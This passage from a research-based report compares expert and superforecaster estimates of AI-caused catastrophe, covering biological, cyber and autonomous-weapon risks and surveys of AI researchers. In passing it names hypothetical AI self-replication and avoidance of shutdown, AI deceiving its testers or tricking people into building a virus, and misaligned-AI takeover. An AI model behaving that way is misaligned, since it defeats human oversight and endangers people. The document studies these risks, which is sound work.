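Even with rapid progress, the probability by 2050 is about 5%, compared with 62% for the smaller event. The causes may also differ, so the ranking of causes for the smaller event doesn't show which are most likely here. A power failure or a transport accident could easily kill 50 people, but it is hard to see how either would kill 800 million.

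In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. The institute's first survey described it as able to do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, with scientific breakthroughs still coming almost entirely from humans. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, AI researchers do years of work in months or less, and robots can fix the plumbing in an unfamiliar home. Forecasts for the slow scenario deserve less weight the more existing systems exceed its description.

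Anyone who wants a single forecast needs to know how likely each scenario is, including a moderate one between the two. One LEAP question asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. In 2025, the average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. These figures are not the probabilities of the scenarios, since an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. Murphy and colleagues first presented them as probabilities and later corrected this.

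The fivefold difference between the scenarios may not be entirely due to faster AI. A forecaster might think, for example, that AI will progress rapidly only if the great powers are racing each other, and that the race itself makes war more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute says its comparison only partly identifies the additional risk from rapid progress.

Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules in time. An event that kills 50 people could make the larger catastrophe less likely in this way, but not if governments ignore it or the first serious failure is already enormous.

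Forecasters also gave the probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute divided each person's figure for AI by their figure for all causes. AI's median share of the risk was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

These shares depend on what people count as caused by AI. Forecasters who attributed a larger share to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. Others considered the main dangers outside AI substantial in their own right. Two people could agree on the chance that a false alarm from an AI monitoring system starts a nuclear war, but disagree about whether to count that war as an AI catastrophe.

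The panel also expects rapid AI progress to bring benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of the next survey. The median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow.

### The tournament of 2022

The institute had already asked about catastrophes of this size in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, reports that the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

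The tournament had four stages. Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group. Next, they worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally each team read another team's arguments. The institute rewarded people for accuracy and for persuading others.

Despite months of discussion, the two groups remained far apart on AI:

| Caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
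|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. In LEAP, by contrast, superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than experts for the disaster that kills at least 50 people. Superforecasters don't simply give low probabilities to anything bad that AI might do, although the two studies involved different experts and took place almost four years apart. (The two groups in the XPT were about equally accurate on 38 shorter-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.)

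The superforecasters' 2.1% in the XPT is close to LEAP's 2% for slow progress, and the AI experts' 12% is close to LEAP's 10% for rapid progress, so the two XPT groups may have disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives reason to doubt that. In it, 22 people who disagreed about the danger tried to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group, made up of experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The study's definition of existential catastrophe included extinction and any collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

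The participants looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected even this answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other's view during the study.

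The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low wellbeing or extinction in that time. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about what will happen this century, including how quickly AI will become powerful and how well people will respond.

### Why the Delphi panel's figures look higher

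LEAP's experts gave a roughly 16% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2031. For almost the same period, the Delphi experts gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their threshold for deaths was more than a million, 20,000 times as high as LEAP's.

| | LEAP's harm event | Delphi catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | At least 50 | More than 1 million |
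| Financial loss | At least $100 billion | At least $100 billion |
| Other harm | Doesn't count | Counts, for example permanent authoritarian rule |
| Causes | Any AI-driven event | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| Period | By 2031 | Five years from late 2025 |
| Summary figure | About 16%, from medians | 21%, a mean |

An AI attack that killed a million people would meet both definitions, but an AI error that killed 60 would meet only LEAP's. If both groups had the same beliefs and considered only single events that cause deaths or financial losses, LEAP's figure would have to be at least as high as the other group's. Even if the one-in-four chance by 2031 were unconditional, LEAP's figure of 25% would be surprisingly low for such a broad and easily met definition.

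The financial threshold could explain much of this, because it is practically the same in both studies and the Delphi question didn't require the loss to come from a single event. LEAP's cybercrime forecasts show how large losses could become when added across many events. With slow AI progress, the median expert expects Americans to report losses of $25 billion to the FBI in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If losses grow steadily between those years, the total for 2026 to 2030 is about $171 billion. With rapid progress, the forecasts are $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion, for a total of about $242 billion.

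These totals include crimes committed without AI. Still, a Delphi expert who added up several years of AI-assisted cybercrime could reach $100 billion without expecting any exceptional attack. LEAP requires a single event that costs more than the median expert, even assuming rapid progress, expects Americans to lose to all reported cybercrime in 2031.

The Delphi study's definition of catastrophe also includes political harm, such as an authoritarian takeover that nobody could undo. This broader definition probably affects the study's figure for power centralisation more than its figure for weapons and cyberattacks. LEAP covers political harm in a separate question. The median LEAP expert gives about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

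LEAP's figure also comes from medians, while the Delphi figure is a mean, and a very worried minority may have raised it. So the typical Delphi expert could be less worried than the typical LEAP expert.

The Delphi experts' 21% estimate assumes business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimate was 12%, which is below LEAP's figure. LEAP's members had to predict what people would actually do, so their estimate may already allow for some precautions.

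The format of the Delphi question may also have raised its figures. Someone with no idea how to divide the 100 points might give 20 to each of the five levels of harm. That would put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, almost exactly the average for weapons and cyberattacks. LEAP's question asked about a single event, so its respondents had no points to divide. The Delphi experts did not all divide their points equally, since other risks had lower averages, but even a partial tendency to spread them out would make extreme outcomes seem more likely.

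Finally, the Delphi raters were specialists who chose to assess weapons and cyberattacks, while LEAP's experts included economists and others who may rarely think about them. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributes. The institute could find out by asking some LEAP members the Delphi question and the others its own question, then reporting both means and medians.

Despite these differences, cyberattacks rank near the top in both studies. Where accidents rank probably depends more on the size of the disaster, because a software fault is much more likely to kill 50 people than a million.

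## Expert estimates of deliberate biological, cyber and military harm

The Delphi study puts biological, cyber and autonomous weapons into a single category, and LEAP's ranking of causes does not include percentages. Specialists in biology and computer security have made narrower estimates, some of which can be compared with what has happened since. There are far fewer numerical estimates for autonomous weapons.

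### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts included staff of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Twenty-seven of the 46 experts said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. The median expert gave a probability of 0.3%.

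The participants then made new forecasts under thirteen assumptions about what large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) could do. One assumption was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments. In that case, the median expert put the probability at 1.5%, five times the earlier estimate. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

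These are annual probabilities. If the risk were 1.5% every year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in five years would be about 7.3%. At 0.3% a year, it would be about 1.5%. The Delphi experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe over five years, and their threshold for deaths was ten times higher. Unless they were much more worried about biology than these specialists, most of the 21% must come from something else, probably cyberattacks.

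The experts thought precautions would work well. Assuming that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safety rules), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. These measures would therefore undo about nine tenths of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%. The Delphi experts expected precautions to cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by only 43%, but their survey didn't specify which precautions to assume.

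Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The condition for the 1.5% forecast had therefore been met before the study came out in July.

Later in 2025, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a slightly broader event, an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median of 0.3%, which matches the old baseline rather than the 1.5% estimate. A model had already passed the test by then, so if forecasters really thought that passing it made an epidemic five times as likely,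 this group should have given a higher figure. Perhaps many of them hadn't heard of the result, or this group was less worried to begin with. People may also exaggerate when asked how a hypothetical discovery would change their minds.

Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as human-caused, so the 0.3% in their survey includes laboratory leaks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a December 2025 report by Luca Righetti for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers only deliberate attacks by lone terrorists. Righetti writes that if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

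Righetti equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, averaged over many years with no deaths and a few with a great many. Dividing 10,000 by the increase of 0.5 percentage points gives about two million deaths per epidemic, which would pass the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe.

### A trial with 153 novices

All these forecasts depend on how much a chatbot helps a person in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without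 the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the group with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

Before the results came in, the median forecast in Parry and colleagues' survey was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group, very different from the actual results. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

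Specialists therefore underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. The models available to participants included o3, which had passed the test. A model can evidently meet the condition that experts associated with a fivefold risk without measurably changing whether a novice finishes the work.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited training in biology performed at or above expert level with the help of LLMs, but the tasks were done at a computer rather than in a laboratory.

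### What the null result leaves open

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the comparison lost most of its statistical power. They calculate that a trial like this had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be the effect if AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

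Other results from the same trial suggest that AI helped a little. More people in the AI group grew cells successfully (69% against 55%), and they did so about six days earlier. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and these users.

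The trial is mainly a baseline for later models, since the newest model in it came out in August 2025, sixteen months ago. Some obstacles were faults of the models, which often gave wrong answers about materials, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Others involved manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, and a better chatbot may not change that much.

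The result also doesn't apply to trained biologists, who can recognise a bad suggestion and ask a better question. The study didn't cover everything an attacker would have to do, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

Forecasters in the second survey expected only slow improvement. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did, their median forecast for the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 would be 0.7%. In their view, even a fivefold increase in beginners' success rate would roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs a motive, money and luck as well as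 skill.

Righetti is an author of the 2025 forecasting study, the trial and the report on lone terrorists, so these works are not fully independent of one another.

### Estimates of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, computer security specialists Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculate the expected damage per year by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

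Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four quantities by only 20%, the expected damage rises to nearly $21 million, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. AI can therefore double the harm without greatly increasing any one of them. Murray and colleagues found no single quantity that accounted for most of the increase across their scenarios.

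Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage. But human experts made estimates for only one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, an LLM simulated five different experts. Where both humans and the LLM gave estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so their results support only a general judgement that AI makes most kinds of cyberattack somewhat worse.

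*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) addresses large disasters more directly. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and some worms destroy the data they reach. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the two worst worms, both from 2017, caused about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) of damage. With modest changes, either might have caused around $100 billion.

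Between 17 and 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters took part in each round of a survey run from July 2025 to January 2026. Their median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that freely downloadable AI models without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to make the tools for such a worm.

The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model is far better at this work than anything available during the survey. They don't think the assumption holds yet, since no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public when they wrote.

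Their history of worms is also evidence about how many people want to cause destruction, a question that Yampolskiy's argument left open. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. They stopped mainly because better security made it too difficult. If AI removed that difficulty, plenty of people would probably be willing to release worms.

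An attack on the electricity supply looks harder. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (Matthew van der Merwe, July 2026) estimates that an attack would have to leave about 100 million Americans without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a power grid has caused. A blackout could still pass LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths long before it caused that much damage.

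### Losses from everyday cybercrime

Most cybercrime consists of many small crimes. LEAP's experts expect Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly, about 52% more than the $46 billion they expect if it progresses slowly. With rapid progress, they see a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many of them expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to be a main cause.

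Both forecasts imply that cybercrime losses will grow more slowly than they have recently. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. They would have to grow by about 14% a year to reach $46 billion in 2031, and by about 22% a year to reach $70 billion, the forecast that assumes rapid progress in AI. The experts may think that defenders will also use AI, or that such fast growth can't last.

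So far, the FBI can attribute only a small part of the losses to AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that victims filed 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. SecureWorld regards the $893 million as a minimum, which is plausible because victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote a fraudulent message.

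Small cybercrimes can add up to very large losses. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the total is $500 billion, an increase of just a fifth due to AI would add $100 billion a year. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), a GovAI report by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, points out that AI companies' safety policies usually deal with single large attacks and can miss damage that accumulates from many small ones. The Delphi study's definition of a catastrophe could include such accumulated damage, but LEAP's could not.

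### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026). The previous record for a theft of this kind was the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers took from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

Even so, the loss was only about a sixteenth of LEAP's $100 billion threshold:

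| Event or total | Amount |
|---|---|
| WannaCry worm, 2017 | about $1 billion |
| Bybit theft, 2025 | $1.5 billion |
| Binance theft, 2026 | $6.3 billion |
| NotPetya worm, 2017 | about $10 billion |
| All cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion |
| LEAP's threshold for one event | $100 billion |

The final damage will also be smaller than the amount stolen. Binance said it or other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and it promised to cover its customers' losses. Theft moves money to someone else, unlike a worm that wipes a hospital's records, which leaves everyone worse off. It is therefore hard to see how theft alone could cause $100 billion in damage in one event, especially since few institutions hold that much in a form hackers can take.

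People disagreed from the start about AI's role in the theft. The day after it, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) quoted Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at Immunefi, who saw no sign that the attackers had used AI. *Cyber Heist*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, gave more space to experts who think AI is making such attacks worse. Its most specific evidence came from the analytics firm Chainalysis, which had seen thousands of transactions in a short time and concluded that the thieves were using automation to hide the money, though this kind of automation doesn't require AI.

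Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) describes Binance's preliminary report of 3 November. According to the report, the attackers had prepared for months and tricked one developer with a fake job interview. On 20 October they used one of Binance's own AI tools to get from that developer's computer to those of two other engineers. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considered this use of AI the new element and said the other steps did not require a language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*.

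Both sides were partly right. An AI tool contributed to the theft, but it belonged to the victim and helped with one step of an operation that otherwise relied on deceiving employees. It is unclear whether the hackers could have completed that step without the tool.

### Autonomous weapons

Surveys that ask specifically about autonomous weapons mostly ask whether people approve of them.

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 58% of the machine learning researchers surveyed strongly opposed other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons. Only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Three quarters of those who opposed work on the weapons said they would avoid it themselves, and many said they would resign or threaten to.

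This is strong disapproval, but it can't be turned into a forecast. A researcher may oppose autonomous weapons because they could start a war by mistake, or may expect them to work perfectly and still object to letting a machine decide who dies. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of the public in nine countries, covered the second kind of objection. It asked whether people reject lethal autonomy as morally unacceptable, a view that someone can hold "regardless of military usefulness or strategic context", so the answers don't indicate how likely a disaster is.

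An older exercise did compare weapons with other dangers, but only in the hands of criminals and terrorists. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-day workshop where people from universities, the police, government and industry rated possible crimes on the harm to victims, the profit for criminals, how achievable each crime was and how hard it would be to stop. The crimes rated most worrying included faked audio and video of real people, personalised phishing and the use of driverless vehicles in terrorist attacks. Military robots were in the middle group.

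That ranking does not show what armies might do. Military robots scored lower for achievability because criminals have trouble getting hold of them, but a government can order thousands. The ratings also predate ChatGPT, yet the workshop ranked fake content high, as the AI researchers in the ESPAI did a few years later.

Military specialists have mostly offered arguments about escalation instead of probabilities. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, set out the best-known one in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). When a person has to approve each shot, they can stop after the first mistake. An autonomous weapon can repeat the mistake until someone regains control or it runs out of ammunition, and every weapon with the same software may make the same mistake. The danger therefore depends on how much damage the weapons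 can do before people can step in.

The Future of Life Institute worries about deliberate protection against shutdown, but people may also be unable to step in simply because enemies jam radio links. An army that wants its drones to keep working without a link has to accept that it may not be able to call them back.

Some weapons of this sort have already been used. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator. The panel didn't say whether these drones had killed anyone while acting on their own.

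Automated weapons have also made the kind of mistake Scharre describes, on a small scale. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, largely automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing three airmen. That is far below even LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths, and people were able to intervene before it went further. These incidents are little help in estimating the chance of a failure that kills thousands, because the armies of 2003 didn't have large numbers of weapons that could act without a person nearby.

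### Which of the three the first scenario describes

Autonomous weapons fit the words "programmed to do something devastating" best, because their makers give them the aim of killing.

The biological forecasts are about misuse of general-purpose models, though some also include accidental releases. Chin similarly classifies the danger from biological and similar weapons as intentional harm by humans who misuse a capable model.

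Cyberattacks are harder to classify. A hacker who asks a chatbot for help with a worm is misusing a general tool, while one who tells an AI agent to wipe a company's data is giving the agent a destructive aim, though the victim might not notice any difference. The Binance theft counts as misuse because the AI tool was built for ordinary work and the attackers wanted money. As hackers hand more of their work to agents, more cyberattacks will fall under the institute's first scenario, even if the damage stays the same.

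So far, the specialists' estimates mostly concern people who misuse general-purpose tools. Citing these estimates about chatbots and hackers in support of the first scenario treats them as evidence about autonomous weapons, for which nobody has yet published a comparable forecast.

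## Whose opinion counts as expert opinion

Specialists who estimate the danger from viruses or computer worms may know little about how AI systems work, and most of the AI researchers who answer the ESPAI may know little about viruses or worms. News reports describe both groups and superforecasters as experts, although the three groups know different things.

### Builders, domain specialists and forecasters

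People who build AI systems know what current models can do, how fast they are improving and how training can go wrong. Those at the leading companies also see models before release. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Someone with Hubinger's job is a good person to ask about scenarios that depend on whether a model could deceive its testers.

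The rest of the scenario usually lies outside the work of people who build AI. An engineer has no special insight into whether a general would deploy a drone swarm, or whether hospitals could contain an epidemic. Grace and colleagues make a similar point about their own respondents, who are experts in AI research but may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors. People who know the technology also disagree with each other. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that most forecasts from LEAP's panel, which includes people from the AI industry, fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

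Domain specialists know what it would take for a dangerous AI capability to cause deaths. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily produce a virus that wipes out humanity. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Xing says that the sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right, and that one misplaced piece ruins the result. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter AI could trick a person into building the virus and releasing it. Xing's knowledge of laboratories helps in judging how hard the work is, but it isn't enough to determine how persuasive a future AI would be.

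Domain specialists can also misjudge AI itself. Most participants in the 2025 study of epidemics expected AI to match virologists on a written test years later than it did.

Forecasters have a measured record of putting sensible numbers on uncertain events, which the other two groups usually lack. They are used to asking how often similar things have happened before, but for human extinction there are no similar events to count. A generalist may also not know enough to tell one technical danger from another, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed specialists for that reason. Geoffrey Hinton thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is not unreasonable, but he also says "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, IBTimes Australia).

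A single estimate often needs more than one kind of knowledge. Suppose an AI engineer judges that there is a 50% chance of a public model that can guide a beginner through making a virus, and a biosecurity specialist judges that, if such a model exists, there is a 2% chance that somebody uses it to cause an epidemic. If both are correct, the chance of an epidemic caused this way is 1%. But if the engineer works alone and guesses 20% for the second step, the answer is 10%, and if the specialist works alone and guesses 5% for the first, it is 0.1%. Those two answers differ by a factor of a hundred, although each person was right about their own subject.

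The XPT put the same question to several kinds of people in 2022. Grace and colleagues reprint their median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with 95% intervals:

| Group | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

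The groups were small, so the order of the last three could easily be due to chance. The gap between the superforecasters and the nuclear and biological experts is less likely to be due to chance, because those intervals don't overlap.

### How the estimate changes with the group

Other studies have surveyed a much wider range of people, whose answers differ much more. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. The next month, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

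| Group | Date | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors (ESPAI) | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | Same as for AI authors, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |
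| Harvard audience, after the talk | March 2026 | Same | 60–80% | 56.9% |

The safety leaders' question covered extinction and disempowerment from any cause and didn't mention AI. That breadth should raise the answers, but the question set a deadline of 2100, which should lower them. One respondent was thinking mostly of indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

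The Harvard question asked people to assume that nobody does much to stop the companies. Someone might think the risk is 50% in that case and 5% if governments step in, with a 40% chance that nobody does much. Their overall estimate would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%, or 23%, less than half their answer to the Harvard question. The audience also had to choose one of seven bands, whereas the AI authors typed in a number. The middle band was 40–60%, so anyone who picked it for lack of a better idea would have raised the average.

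The AI authors also answered more than two years before the other groups. In the December 2024 round of the ESPAI, the reported median was 10% and the mean 18%, so part of the gap between AI authors and safety leaders may have closed since 2023.

Even so, differences in wording and date probably don't explain the whole gap between the safety leaders and the AI authors. The least worried of the 59 safety leaders gave 5%, which was the median among the AI authors. The leaders also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 14% or less and a quarter giving 50% or more.

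The Harvard figures are very weak evidence of what people at Harvard think. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Only eight were faculty members or academic researchers, and 22 worked outside both academia and science. The talk's title seems to have attracted people who were already worried about AI. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, whereas only about 40% agreed with the same sentence in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates that Kestin and Soares cite.

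Familiarity with the arguments was not associated with people's estimates before the event, but it was afterwards. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved to a higher band and none to a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. An event of about an hour, co-run by the person whose views it presented, was therefore enough to raise many newcomers' estimates. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

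### Do the worried know more?

In the 2023 ESPAI, the median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was 9% among researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues point out that such a pattern could arise because people who specialise in the danger have studied it, or because it already worried them when they chose the subject.

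(They also report a much bigger gap on a related question: 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. This is hard to square with their own median of 5% for people who had thought more.)

Estimates can also vary widely with where people work, even among people who all know the arguments. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of 44 people, MIRI staff gave much higher estimates than the other respondents.

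*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* compares how strongly safety researchers and other AI experts agree with statements about AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, the average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Still, the survey shows why neither side finds the other's expertise convincing. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the rest.

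### What the safety leaders would prioritise

The summit survey also asked whether people working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into each threat. The clearest preference was for more work on takeovers by humans who use AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted more or much more. The average response was +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), compared with −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI.

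The question was about changes to current spending, so we can't conclude from the answers that the leaders consider a human takeover more likely. A threat that already gets a lot of attention may need less extra money even if it is the most probable. One respondent wanted less work on AI-enabled bioterrorism because they expected national security agencies to deal with it. Another considered all the threats extremely important and chose the most neglected ones. The low score for misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected AI to become able to do most jobs after 2032. Those who expected this sooner leaned towards more work on misalignment.

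The choice of guests may also have influenced the result. A critic of the survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and had recommended essays in favour of working on human takeovers. The organisers agreed that they had selected guests this way to some extent, but thought many had answered before reading the essays.

If the leaders turn out to fear human takeovers most, the Future of Life Institute's two scenarios would not cover their main worry, because a ruler can take over using AI that has no destructive aim and works as intended.

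### The dispute over the survey of AI authors

The 5% figure from the 2023 ESPAI made headlines in January 2024, and some AI researchers objected. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their criticisms. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered many of them in October 2025 in AI Impacts' FAQ on its methods.

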